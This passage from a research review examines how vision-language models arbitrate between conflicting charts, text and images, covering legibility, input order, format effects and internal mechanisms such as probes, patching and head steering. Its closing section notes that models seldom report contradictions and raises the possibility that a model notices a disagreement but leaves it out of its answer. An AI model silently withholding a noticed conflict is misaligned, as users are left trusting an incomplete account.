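The two kinds of conflict differ in several other ways. A chart and a report answer the same question, while the arithmetic prompts contain two unrelated problems. The arithmetic answers also take several steps to work out, but the margin is calculated as if the model had to answer at once. The sign of the margin matched the source of the model's written answer in only 75.4% of arithmetic conflicts. The experiment can't show which of these differences causes the reversal.

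### What models choose when both sources are clean

A model can respond more to damage to the chart than to damage to the report, yet still favour the report when both are clean. For example, a model with a clean margin of +1 favours the report. If heavy blur on the chart moves the margin to +4 and damage to the report moves it to −0.5, then *R*ᵢ is 3, *R*ₜ is 1.5 and *A* is −1.5. The earlier example had the same three values, but its clean margin of −2 favoured the chart.

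The models' written answers do reveal the clean choice, because a share of answers can't rise above 100%. When the chart became unreadable, the share of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers that followed the report rose by 95.7 percentage points. At least 95.7% of its answers must therefore have followed the chart to begin with. When the report became unreadable, the share that followed the chart rose by 3.7 points, so at most 96.3% can have followed it before. The same reasoning gives a narrow range for each model with enough usable answers:

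| Model | Conflicts with usable answers | Gain for report when chart is damaged | Gain for chart when report is damaged | Clean answers that follow the chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 188 | 95.7 | 3.7 | 95.7–96.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 113 | 92.9 | 5.3 | 92.9–94.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 93 | 92.5 | 4.3 | 92.5–95.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 73 | 80.8 | 17.8 | 80.8–82.2% |
| Idefics3-8B | 162 | 72.2 | 24.7 | 72.2–75.3% |
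| InternVL2-8B | 105 | 28.6 | 67.6 | 28.6–32.4% |

Five of these six models preferred the clean chart, most overwhelmingly, even though the report states the figure in words. These percentages cover only the conflicts in which every answer matched one of the sources. For some models, that is fewer than half of the 229 conflicts.

InternVL2-8B mostly followed the report, and its asymmetry was also reversed. Legibility may again be the reason. Ghosh and colleagues ran the model through an interface that shrinks every image to 448 by 448 pixels. Most of the charts were 800 by 557, so even the "clean" ones may have been hard for it to read.

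The ranges are narrow because heavy damage to one source sent nearly all the answers to the other. If a model follows the chart in 96% of cases when both sources are undamaged, that share can fall by 96 points when the chart becomes unreadable but rise by only 4 when the report does. The asymmetry in the written answers therefore reflects little more than the model's preference on undamaged inputs. The margin has no such ceiling, so Ghosh and colleagues base their main comparison on it.

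Two commercial models, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash, show the same pattern on charts. They don't expose the probabilities needed to compute the margin, so the comparison uses only their written answers. With a lightly blurred chart and a clean report, 96.5% of GPT-5.6-Luna's attributable answers and 85.6% of Gemini-3.5-Flash's followed the chart. Both models followed the report much more often when the blur was moderate or heavy. Damaging the report had little effect because they already mostly followed the chart.

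On 300 arithmetic conflicts, GPT-5.6-Luna shifted 61 points away from the text when the text was damaged and 32 points away from the picture when the picture was damaged. It had followed the text in most of the clean conflicts, which left more room for a shift away from text. Ghosh and colleagues ran both commercial models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting and asked only for the answer. Longer reasoning might lead to different choices.

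### Sharp charts with wrong content

Blur makes a chart harder to read but doesn't make its content less accurate. Even a model that adjusted perfectly to legibility would not discount a misleading chart on that basis, because the chart is wrong but easy to read.

In the experiment by Li, Sun and Wattenberg, the wrong scatterplots were as legible as the correct ones, and the shuffled numbers were harder to read. A bias toward the clearer source would therefore have favoured the wrong chart. Similarly, a model given a clean slide from last year and a poor scan of this year's accounts could follow the outdated slide.

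Some misleaders, such as dual axes and 3D effects, make a chart's values harder to read. If a model is less certain about such charts, it might be more likely to follow a table in the same prompt. But a model can also misread a chart with complete certainty. If it takes an inverted axis for a normal one, it will read a falling line as a decrease when the values are actually rising, and the entropy of its answer may be as low as on a faithful chart.

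Ghosh, Zhang, Pezeshkpour and their colleagues did not test misleading charts, so how certain models are about them is still unknown. VisDeception's pairs of faithful and misleading charts could be used to compare models' certainty directly, at least for open models, whose token probabilities researchers can read.

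## How order, format and wording change which source is followed

A model may change its answer when a chart and a report swap places in the prompt, even if neither becomes harder to read. Rewriting the instructions or pasting the report in as a screenshot can have the same effect. Legibility and certainty therefore do not fully explain which source a model follows. These effects also complicate the older view that models generally trust text over images, because researchers who test only one layout can mistake its effect for a preference.

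### The case that models trust text

In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues tested ten models from 2024 on 5,500 questions about photographs, documents (including charts and tables), mathematical figures and web pages. Each question appeared with an accurate text, a false one and an unrelated passage from Wikipedia, and the prompt warned that the text might contain errors.

Their measure, the text preference ratio, uses only questions that a model answers one way from the image alone and another way from the text alone. It divides the number of answers that match the text by the number that match either source. If 60 answers match the text, 20 match the image and 20 match neither, the ratio is 60 / 80 = 75%. These are the ratios for five of the models when the text was false:

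| Model | Photographs | Documents | Mathematical figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 85.5% | 87.8% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.4% | 52.1% | 80.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 29.2% | 37.4% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o | 27.1% | 18.0% | 49.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 9.6% | 3.2% | 29.1% |

False text cut LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy on documents from 53.6% to 10.0%, but lowered Claude Sonnet's only from 87.0% to 84.6%. Deng and colleagues called this tendency to trust text over the image "blind faith in text", which describes the weaker models best. Even in 2024, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet followed the image more often than false text on all three kinds of material.

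To explain the pattern, they point to training data, most of which is text. They derive two upper limits on a model's expected error, one for text and one for images, after training on *N* text-only examples and *M* examples with images. Both limits contain a term for how much the two kinds of data differ, weighted by *M* / (*N* + *M*) for text and *N* / (*N* + *M*) for images. If there is nine times as much text, the weights are 0.1 for text and 0.9 for images. A higher limit doesn't mean the error itself is higher, though, and the argument doesn't explain why models that all learned mostly from text differ so much.

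The source that gave its answer more directly had the advantage both in *Words or Vision* and in the experiment by Li, Sun and Wattenberg, though their results seem to conflict. One false description in *Words or Vision* gives the time of a conference session as 2:00 to 5:00 p.m., so a model can copy the answer. In the experiment by Li, Sun and Wattenberg, wrong scatterplots overrode correct numbers, but the model had to find a curve in a shuffled list of numbers, while the wrong chart showed a line at a glance.

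Directness cannot fully explain which source a model follows. The reports in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues also stated their figures in words, but most models followed the chart.

### Moving the image after the text

In *Same Evidence, Different Judgments*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of order. Their prompts resemble everyday requests in which a user attaches a file and describes it wrongly. In one introductory example, a user names Method A as the best in a plot that ranks Method B first, but the experiments use photographs and speech recordings.

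Every prompt begins by telling the model to answer according to the attachment. The attachment and the description come next, in either order, followed by the question and two possible answers. The false descriptions usually alter a single fact, such as the colour of a cup. Because the prompt tells the model to use the attachment, following the description is a mistake.

The table shows how often three vision-language models chose the image's answer, for 240 images from each of two collections. The false description lowers this rate, and the last column shows the share of that drop that is recovered when the image comes second. For the first row, it is (45.0 − 28.3) / (91.5 − 28.3) = 26%.

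| Model and image collection | Image alone | Image, then description | Description, then image | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, GQA | 91.5% | 28.3% | 45.0% | 26% |
| Idefics3-8B, GQA | 89.6% | 41.0% | 67.7% | 55% |
| Pixtral-12B, GQA | 91.5% | 23.5% | 35.6% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, VQAv2 | 99.2% | 70.0% | 85.0% | 51% |
| Idefics3-8B, VQAv2 | 97.5% | 66.9% | 95.0% | 92% |
| Pixtral-12B, VQAv2 | 97.1% | 61.7% | 75.8% | 40% |

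Putting the image second raised the number of image-based answers in all six cases, by 12.1 to 28.1 percentage points. Three speech models shifted in the same direction on two sets of recordings, by 9.8 to 27.5 points, which recovered 14% to 37% of the loss. The share of the apparent reliance on text that order explains therefore ranges from a small part to nearly all. In most cases the remaining loss is still large, so order alone does not account for the influence of false descriptions.

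The choice of images mattered too. In both orders, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Pixtral-12B mostly followed the description on GQA and the image on VQAv2.

The effect of order depends on the inputs conflicting. When Li, Wang and colleagues replaced the false description with an unrelated one, reversing the order changed the vision models' scores by less than 3 points. A general tendency to favour the last input doesn't fully explain the effect, because when the correct and false information both came as text, the effect of swapping them ranged from −11.4 to +55.6 points, with no consistent direction.

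In these experiments, the question and options still followed the image, so the results don't show that an image should always come at the very end of a prompt. *Where the Image Sits* (Zhang, 2026) tested four image positions in ordinary multiple-choice questions without any conflict. Seven open models averaged 70.8% accuracy with the image at the start and 70.9% with it just before the question, but only 52.2% with it after the answer options. That last position changed 41.0% of the models' choices. A likely reason is that a model processes its input in order, so its vectors for the question and options can't include information from an image that comes later.

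### One conflict in two orders

Testing a model with the sources in only one order can mislabel it, as the California conflict from Ghosh and colleagues can illustrate. The chart gives a poverty rate of 11.8% and the report gives 14.8%. Suppose a model slightly favours the report but more strongly favours whichever source comes second.

The log-odds of the chart's answer are the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the report's answer. They are positive when the model gives the chart's answer the higher probability. In this invented example, the model's lean towards the report contributes −0.3, and placing a source second shifts the log-odds by 0.8 towards that source's answer.

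| Order | Log-odds of the chart's answer | Probability of 11.8 | Apparent preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart, then report | −0.3 − 0.8 = −1.1 | 25% | Text |
| Report, then chart | −0.3 + 0.8 = +0.5 | 62% | Image |

Testing only the first order would suggest that the model strongly prefers text, while testing only the second would suggest that it prefers images. The average of the two log-odds is −0.3, which corresponds to a 43% chance of choosing the chart's answer, so the model leans only slightly towards text.

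The difference between the two log-odds is 0.5 − (−1.1) = 1.6. Li, Wang and colleagues call this the swap score, and it averaged between 0.42 and 4.77 in their experiments. Reporting it beside the average of the two log-odds helps distinguish a model that weighs both sources equally from one that always follows the second source, since either can produce an average near zero.

### When the instructions move too

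*Words or Vision* had reported the opposite effect of order. Placing the text before the image made one model, Phi-3.5, rely more on the text. Li, Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5-VL-3B and found the same pattern. Moving the image after the text lowered the share of image-based answers from 42.6% to 28.9%.

The reason appears to be that the original procedure moved the task instructions along with the evidence. It swapped the position of the image with that of a block containing the false description, the instructions and the warning about errors.

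To separate the two changes, they put the original instructions and warning at the start every time and swapped only the image and the description. They used 807 questions that the model could answer correctly from each source alone. Moving the image last raised the share of image-based answers by 9.5 points, whereas the original procedure had lowered it by 28.6 points on the same questions. The position of the instructions therefore reversed the apparent effect of order, at least for this model. The researchers did not repeat this comparison on Phi-3.5.

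Explicit instructions do not reliably remove these effects. Telling models to prioritize the image if the description conflicts with it left the order effect at 89% to 145% of its original size. In *Words or Vision*, Qwen2-VL-7B followed the text in 16.8% of conflicts when told to focus on the text and in 14.2% when told to focus on the image.

### The same passage as text and as a picture

Charts and reports differ in both content and format. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) held the content fixed by presenting a passage either as text or as a picture of the same words. They tested 13 models on two sets of questions.

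Their first experiment tests whether a model follows a passage that contradicts its stored knowledge. They asked each model every question five times without a passage and kept only the questions it answered the same way each time. They then supplied a passage supporting a different answer and asked three more times. The model counts as following the passage only if all three answers match it.

If *F*ᵢₘₐ₉ₑ is the share of questions on which the model follows the picture and *F*ₜₑₓₜ the share on which it follows the text, the normalized image-over-text gap is

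*G* = 100 × (*F*ᵢₘₐ₉ₑ − *F*ₜₑₓₜ) / (*F*ᵢₘₐ₉ₑ + *F*ₜₑₓₜ)

The gap runs from −100, when the model follows only text, to +100, when it follows only pictures. On one dataset, ConflictQA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 42.9 and a raw difference of 32 points, which together imply that it followed the passage about 53% of the time when the passage was a picture and 21% when it was text. Most of the other models had much smaller gaps in this experiment.

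Dividing by the total makes models comparable but can exaggerate small differences. If a model follows one format on 3% of the questions and the other on 1%, the gap is 50, although the model follows neither format on 96% of the questions.

In the second experiment, the prompt contains two passages, one as text and one as a picture. They support different answers, both of which contradict the model's stored knowledge. Lee and colleagues tested both orders and swapped which passage was the picture. The table shows the gap for six models on ConflictQA.

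| Model | One passage | Picture, then text | Text, then picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +42.9 | +79.4 | +84.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | +15.3 | +1.8 | +63.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni | +1.6 | −38.2 | +79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +4.1 | −69.0 | +73.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | −1.3 | −93.0 | +58.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | −5.3 | −81.6 | −85.7 |

InternVL3-8B almost always follows text when the inputs are in one order and mostly follows pictures when they are in the other. Reversing the order changed the format it followed in 66.6% of individual conflicts, compared with 4.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.9% for LLaVA-v1.6-34B.

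The gap changed sign with input order for 8 of the 13 models on ConflictQA and 6 on NQ-Swap. The NQ-Swap count may be slightly too low, because for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the picture first, the published gap is +33.1 but the raw difference is −20.2, though the two must have the same sign.

The gaps were also usually smaller on NQ-Swap than on ConflictQA. NQ-Swap replaces the answer in an otherwise identical passage, while ConflictQA uses separate passages that argue for the competing answers.

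Wording also had unpredictable effects. A prompt that asked models to consider text and images together brought Qwen2.5-VL-7B closer to balance in both orders. With the picture first, the same prompt made GPT-5.4, which had been nearly balanced, follow pictures far more, raising its gap from 1.8 to 71.3.

### Is there a fixed preference?

Lee and colleagues argue that models have no stable modality preference, and that apparent preferences are "an artifact of the evaluation setup". This seems right for the Qwen and InternVL models on ConflictQA. A claim that one of these models prefers text or images is hard to interpret without knowing the order of the sources.

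The claim that the set-up alone determines the result goes too far for some of the other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 favoured pictures in all six combinations of experiment, order and dataset, although some of the gaps were small. Both LLaVA models favoured text in all six. If the claim were true, models that received the same kinds of prompt should not differ so consistently.

The effect of order is also more regular than the word "artifact" might suggest. On ConflictQA, all of the 13 models except GPT-4o and LLaVA-v1.6-34B moved towards the picture when it came second. This agrees with what Li, Wang and colleagues found for photographs and speech. On NQ-Swap, however, only 8 of the 13 published gaps moved that way, and some of the changes were tiny.

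A model's consistent preference for or against images can depend on how those images are prepared. LLaVA and Qwen models resize and divide images differently before encoding them. When Lee and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL images prepared in LLaVA's way, its gap on single passages from NQ-Swap fell from +9.7 to −37.2, close to the smaller LLaVA model's −34.9. This may be another effect of legibility, since the change may have made the words harder to read. Giving LLaVA images prepared in Qwen's way moved its gap only to −30.9, so image preparation cannot be the whole explanation.

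The results support a narrower definition of a model's preference, as its average choice across layouts for one kind of material. Some models clearly favor one source on average, while for others this preference is small compared with the effect of order. Neither result transfers directly to charts, because a picture of a passage still gives its answer in words.

### What chart experiments have controlled

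Given these findings, the claim that models favour charts over text in general requires evidence from more than one layout. An experiment with a single layout can still support the claim that a wrong chart changes a model's answers, as long as it compares the wrong chart with a blank image or a correct chart in the same position.

A thorough test would reverse the order of the chart and the text, swap any labels such as "Source A" and "Source B", and try the instructions before and after the evidence. That makes eight prompts for each conflict, or 1,832 for the 229 conflicts collected by Ghosh and colleagues. The test could also vary the wording, for example by calling the text "the data" in one version and "a user's description" in another. If the model still followed the chart on average and in most of the layouts, it would be reasonable to call this visual dominance.

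The chart studies so far have not adequately tested how order, labels and instructions affect which source a model follows. Li, Sun and Wattenberg do not report varying any of these, and their paper does not specify whether the numbers or the chart came first. Their blank-image control still shows that the chart's content mattered, but the size of the effect could differ if the inputs were reversed.

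The issue is more serious for Tonglet and colleagues, because they conclude that models favour the chart over the table. They do not report comparing the two possible orders, and their prompt described the table as the chart's own values, which may have led models to treat the table as a secondary source. Li, Wang and colleagues report that *Mixed Signals*, which uses formulas and plots, also had a fixed layout.

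Ghosh and colleagues did the most to control for these effects. They alternated the source labels and used neutral wording. They also tested a change of framing on arithmetic conflicts, and it altered the size of their main effect but not its direction. However, for at least two of the open models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Phi-3.5-Vision, the input template always put the image before the entire prompt, so alternating the labels did not change the chart's position.

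That layout puts the image before the instructions and the report, the same order that favoured the image in the original procedure of *Words or Vision*. LLaVA-1.6-7B followed the clean chart in about four fifths of the usable conflicts, and some of that preference could come from the template.

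## What happens inside the model when chart and text disagree

Reordering the inputs or blurring the chart can change a model's answer, but the answer alone doesn't show why. A model that gets a chart wrong may have failed to read it, or may have read it and then not used what it read. To tell these apart, researchers examine the values a model computes between its input and its answer. This requires access to the model's internals, so the evidence comes from open models. Most of it concerns photographs rather than charts.

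Vision-language models process their input through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer updates the vector at every token's position, and these intermediate values are called activations. Each layer also runs several attention operations in parallel, called heads, which can gather information from different tokens. The model uses the vector at the last position to choose the next token, so information from the chart must reach that position to affect the answer.

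### Probes, attention and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations. Suppose a model sees 500 bar charts, and a probe learns from the activations for 400 of them to tell whether the left bar is taller. If the probe is right about the other 100, the activations contain that information. But Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* that a probe can rely on features the model ignores. A failed probe is only limited evidence that the information is missing, because a more complex classifier might have found it.

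Attention analysis measures how much weight the heads give to each token. A large weight on the chart suggests that the chart matters, but this evidence is only correlational. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, picked out heads in Qwen3-VL-8B that attend strongly to the relevant part of an image, then forced them to attend to either the right or the wrong part. None of their 12 sets of heads steered the answers significantly better than random heads from the same layers. For some sets, however, blocking attention to the image hurt accuracy more than doing the same to random heads.

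Interventions change the activations and check whether the answer changes too. The most common one is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. Say a model reads chart A as 40 and chart B as 60. Let *M* be the log-probability of "40" minus that of "60", with a value of +4 for chart A and −6 for chart B. The researcher runs chart B again, but replaces the activations for the top of the bar with those from chart A, and *M* becomes −1. The restored share is

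*R* = (*M*ₚₐₜ꜀ₕₑ𝒹 − *M*_B) / (*M*_A − *M*_B) = (−1 + 6) / (4 + 6) = 0.5

so these activations carry about half of the difference between the two answers. Another intervention, ablation, sets a component's output to zero. Patching tests whether a component is enough to produce a behaviour, and ablation tests whether the model needs it.

### Chart information that does not reach the answer

In *Encoded but Not Routed*, Kumar, Ho and colleagues (2026) used probes to study why models check scientific claims less accurately against a chart than against a table of the same data. They gave three open models 162 claims, each with a table or one of four kinds of chart, and asked whether the evidence supported or refuted the claim.

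They trained one kind of probe on the activations at the last position of the prompt and another on the activations averaged over all positions. The table gives the models' accuracy and the probes' AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen supported claim above a refuted one, so a probe that guesses scores 50.

| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
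| Model's accuracy, table | 67.5 | 80.9 | 69.1 |
| Model's accuracy, bar chart | 66.0 | 68.5 | 56.2 |
| Probe at last position, table | 72.7 | 83.4 | 72.2 |
| Probe at last position, bar chart | 61.9 | 72.2 | 63.3 |
| Probe on average, bar chart | 88.3 | 88.9 | 86.8 |
| Probe on claim without evidence | 58.5 | 67.4 | 62.0 |

With bar charts, probes predicted the right verdict much better from activations averaged over all positions than from those at the last position. InternVL3-8B judged 56.2% of the claims correctly, while a probe on its averaged activations reached 82.7% accuracy. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the models extract the relevant information from charts but fail to bring it to the position where they produce the answer.

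The two model families seem to fail differently. In the final layer, the Qwen models gave the image only 4% to 11% of the attention it would get if they spread attention evenly over all tokens. InternVL3-8B gave the image 93% of that even share but did worse on charts than either Qwen model. Kumar and colleagues infer that the Qwen models largely bypass the chart, while InternVL attends to it but doesn't integrate the information.

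A second prompt, which told the models to describe the chart before judging the claim, also had opposite effects on different models. InternVL3-8B improved from 56.2% to 59.9%, but Qwen2.5-VL-32B fell from 68.5% to 63.6% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 66.0% to 45.7%. The researchers looked at a handful of failures by the smallest Qwen model and mostly found values or names that were not in the chart.

The paper's main conclusion calls for caution because the charts might contain some cue to the verdict. The probe could predict the verdict from the averaged activations at every layer, including early ones, where the model has had little chance to compare the claim with the chart. A probe trained on the charts without the claims would test for such a cue, but Kumar and colleagues report only the reverse control, with claims and no charts. They also chose the best layer using the test data, which inflates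 the scores somewhat.

The verdict may form after the last position of the prompt. The standard prompt told the models to think step by step before answering, so a model could still collect information from the chart while writing its reasoning.

Low attention to the chart in the final layer does not prove that a model bypassed it, because earlier layers may already have copied the useful parts into the text's positions. In *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, Niu, Zhu and Che (2026) found signs of this in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They swapped two entries in a chart's legend, then patched in the original legend's activations, which restored 97% of the preference for the original answer. The figure fell to 54% when they also reset a later layer's activations at the words in the question that name the data series. Much of the legend's influence therefore passed through the text.

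### Where the choice between sources appears

Other studies use images that contradict what a model learned in training. A model that calls a blue banana yellow may have missed the colour, or it may have detected the blue but answered from its knowledge of bananas. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, examined ten models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on 493 such recoloured objects. They applied each model's final output step to the activations of every layer, a technique called the logit lens. This gives a rough idea of which answer the model would choose if it stopped at that layer.

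The average depth at which the image's colour overtook the expected colour ranged from 36% of the way through the layers in DeepSeek-Janus to 71% in Qwen2-VL. By the last layer, the image's colour had the higher score for 58% to 96% of the objects.

When the models failed to answer with the image's colour, their activations still encoded it. The activations for the blue and yellow versions of an object differed about as much in failures as in successes, and probes could read the colour almost equally well in both. This is good evidence that failing to detect the colour is not the main cause of these errors. The researchers also stress that the gap between the two scores in the last layer predicts a model's success rate, but this correlation is unsurprising because a success is by definition a case where the image's colour has the higher score there.

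Nooralahzadeh and colleagues then copied activations from the model's run on the normal picture into its run on the recoloured one. Replacing the activations at all positions in a middle layer changed between 60% and 84% of answers from the image's colour to the expected one. Replacing only those at the image's positions had nearly the same effect in most models, while replacing only those at the text's positions had almost no effect. This shows that information from the image still affects the answer at that depth. It doesn't isolate a step where the model chooses between image and knowledge, because the inserted activations came from a picture of a yellow banana, for which both sources support "yellow".

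In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) looked for the individual heads involved. They showed LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Gemma3-12B absurd scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun, with an unfinished sentence such as "The wolf is howling at the". The models favoured "moon" without the picture, but when shown the pictures, they scored the knowledge-based word above the one matching the picture in only about a quarter of cases.

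In LLaVA-NeXT, the attention blocks tended to raise the score of the word that matched the image, while the feed-forward blocks, which store much of the model's factual knowledge, tended to raise the score of the expected word. Both effects were strongest near the end of the network. The 20 attention heads that most favoured the word that matched the image gave 61% of their attention to the image, compared with 22% for the average head.

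Ortu and colleagues weakened these heads' attention to the image and strengthened attention to text in the 20 heads that most favoured the expected word. Knowledge-based answers rose to 74% in LLaVA-NeXT and 83% in Gemma3. The opposite change reduced them to 16% in LLaVA-NeXT. Changing 100 random heads in the same way had little effect. Suppressing the image-favouring heads' attention to the image didn't affect accuracy on ordinary questions about which objects a picture contains, so these heads seem to matter mainly when image and knowledge conflict.

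### The image as the default

Models may favour the image because using it takes less additional processing. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (*Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, 2026) showed five models a picture of a blue strawberry and asked what colour strawberries usually are. The question doesn't depend on the picture, yet accuracy fell from above 90% with a normal picture to between 18% and 56% with the blue one.

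The researchers took cases where each model could name either colour when asked for it, and used patching to find the heads that distinguished the two tasks. These were fewer than 5% of all heads, mostly in the second half of the network. Zeroing the ones that promoted the requested answer changed 68% to 96% of the knowledge-based answers, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of the image-based ones. Without these heads, the models mostly gave the colour in the image.

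Part of this asymmetry may come from how Lietzow and colleagues found the heads. They kept the image the same and changed "here" to "usually" in the question, so removing the heads may partly stop the model from responding to the word "usually". When they selected heads by changing the image, removing them altered up to 41% of the image-based answers, and the asymmetry was smaller but still present.

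If charts work the same way, a model might need extra processing to ignore a misleading one. But the numbers in a table come from the prompt, while a strawberry's usual colour is stored in the model's weights, and the attention heads that retrieve that colour may not be involved in reading a table.

### Conflicts between an image and a caption

In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) studied a case closer to that of a chart beside a report. They paired photographs with false captions and asked four models to report the content of either the image or the caption. Probes could recover from the activations the contents of both and whether they agreed. The contents were clearest in earlier layers, and whether they agreed was clearest in later ones. The models often reported the wrong source even though their activations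 contained the information needed to answer correctly.

To see which source dominated, the researchers grouped the last layer's activations into clusters and checked whether these matched the images or the captions. The better the clusters matched the requested source, the more accurate the models were (r = 0.94). Since the answer comes directly from the last layer, this correlation may describe the model's choice more than explain it.

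Changing single heads gives stronger evidence. Hua and colleagues multiplied the output of one head in Qwen2.5-VL by ten. On one set of photographs, this raised accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2% on questions about the image and from 86.0% to 92.3% on questions about the caption. They call this a router head because it promotes whichever source the question is about. Amplifying another head favoured the image regardless of the question, which raised accuracy on image questions to 96.3% but cut it on caption questions to 55.0%. Amplifying the router head worked less well on photographs of birds, where it lowered accuracy on caption questions by almost 5 points.

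### Steering the choice, and what it costs

Pan and colleagues also ran their conflict test on Qwen3-VL-8B with blurred photographs. These are the percentages of answers:

| Blur radius in pixels | Correct from image alone | Image's answer, with text | Text's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.4 | 47.3 | 42.2 |
| 2 | 84.1 | 40.0 | 49.3 |
| 5 | 77.4 | 14.1 | 74.0 |
| 10 | 65.1 | 3.2 | 84.7 |

At the strongest blur, the model could still answer 65.1% of the questions from the image, but when the text disagreed, it followed the text and gave the image's answer only 3.2% of the time. A small loss of clarity can therefore greatly change how often the model follows each source, as one would expect if the choice depends on relative uncertainty.

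To control which source the model followed, Pan and colleagues looked for what they call arbitration heads. They ran the model with both sources, with the image alone and with the text alone. Then they patched each head's output from the single-source runs into the run that used both. A head scored highly if its image-only output moved the answer towards the image and its text-only output moved it towards the text. Ten examples were enough to pick 30 heads from more than a thousand.

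During normal use, the method adds a number to these heads' attention scores for the trusted source and subtracts the same number from their scores for the other. The standard setting for the most influential head is 30. Because attention turns scores into weights exponentially, this multiplies the trusted source's weight relative to the other's by *e*⁶⁰, about 10²⁶. The strongest heads then give almost no weight to the other source, although the rest of the model can still use it.

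Here are the percentages of answers that matched the image on the same set of conflicts, without blur:

| Model | Image alone | Both sources | Told to follow image | Steered to image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 85.4 | 47.3 | 61.1 | 79.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.4 | 32.7 | 48.8 | 59.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 86.8 | 33.5 | 38.8 | 61.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 82.5 | 30.1 | 41.9 | 51.7 |

Steering worked better than an instruction for all four models. Steering toward the text instead, which matters more to someone who trusts the data over a chart, produced answers that matched the text 81% to 87% of the time. Steering 30 random heads in Qwen3-VL-8B had almost no effect, and steering random heads from the same layers raised the share of answers matching the image to only 54.8%. Kadir and Sonntag found that random sets can vary widely in their effect, so it would help to see results from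 many of them.

Deleting the untrusted source would have worked even better than steering in most cases. InternVL3-8B gave the image's answer 51.7% of the time when steered towards it, but 82.5% of the time when given no text. Keeping both sources is still useful because they usually agree, and text that agreed with the image raised accuracy to about 94% or more for every model.

Pan and colleagues therefore developed a version that steers strongly only when the image and text seem to conflict. It compares the model's predictions from the image alone with those from the text alone, which requires two additional runs. In the calibration data, it correctly flagged 83% of conflicts but also flagged 26% of matching pairs. Even without this check, steering increased response time by 19% to 42% and raised memory use by over 3 gigabytes for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. Someone also has to specify which source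 the model should rely on.

### Bar height and axis scale

None of these experiments on conflicting sources used charts. Niu and colleagues studied how Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B read exact values from simple bar charts, but without a conflicting text. They found that a bar's height and the axis scale have separable effects inside the model.

Suppose a bar in a chart reads 20. In a second chart, the bar is one step of 10 taller, so it reads 30. In a third, the bar is the original height but every number on the axis is doubled, so it reads 40. Niu and colleagues patched the bar's activations from the second chart and the axis's activations from the third into the model's run on the first. If the model combines them, it should answer 60, which none of the three charts shows. Among the four possible answers, InternVL3.5-8B gave the combined answer the highest score in 99.6% of cases, and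 Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so in 90.8%.

This suggests one way a truncated axis could mislead a model. If the bar's height affected the answer but the scale did not fully adjust it, the model would exaggerate the difference between two bars. The models also had the most trouble with changes to the scale. When the scale changed, Qwen read both versions of a chart correctly in 72% of cases and InternVL in 85%, compared with about 95% when the bar's height changed. But the patching experiments covered only charts the models had read correctly, and every axis started at zero, so they don't show what happens when a chart does mislead a model.

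### Under-used charts and overriding charts

Kumar and colleagues found that models made too little use of charts, while Li, Sun and Wattenberg found that a wrong chart could override the numbers beside it. These results are compatible, partly because Kumar and colleagues gave the models either a chart or a table, never both. A model can use charts poorly and still follow a chart over a shuffled list of numbers if it uses the list even less well.

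The tasks also needed different information. Checking a claim against a scientific chart may require several exact values, whereas a wrong scatterplot can mislead a model just by suggesting that the points follow a straight line. The overall shape might easily influence the answer even if the model loses the exact values while processing the chart. The model could then both underuse a chart and be misled by it.

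Tartaglini and colleagues provide the closest evidence for this idea. They asked three open models about scatterplots and found that probes could often read the correct coordinates from the vision encoder even when the model answered incorrectly. Supplying the correct coordinates as text helped with questions about one or a few points, but generally worsened performance on tasks about patterns across many points, such as correlations and clusters. Reading exact numbers and judging overall patterns therefore seem to place different demands on a model.

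Still, Tartaglini and colleagues did not pair correct coordinates with a wrong chart, so the explanation remains untested. Researchers could test it by giving an open model a list of numbers and a mismatched chart, then asking one question about the overall trend and another about a single value. Patching in activations from the correct chart would show how much the wrong one influenced each answer. If the explanation is right, the patch should change the answer about the trend much more often than the answer about the single value.

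## Whether models notice and report the contradiction

Using probes, Hua, Yun and Pavlick could detect from a model's activations whether a photograph and its caption agreed. Users don't see activations, though, and models seldom mention such disagreements in their responses. In Li, Sun and Wattenberg's cluster task, only 7 of 800 responses did.

A model may fail to report the contradiction because it doesn't recognize that the chart is badly designed, because it reads both inputs well but never compares them, or because it notices the disagreement and leaves it out of its answer. A model that does mention the problem may still take no action, such as withholding a conclusion or repairing the chart. Recognizing a bad chart, comparing the inputs, reporting a disagreement and acting on it are separate abilities, and a model can have one without the others.

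### Why silence is worse than an ordinary mistake

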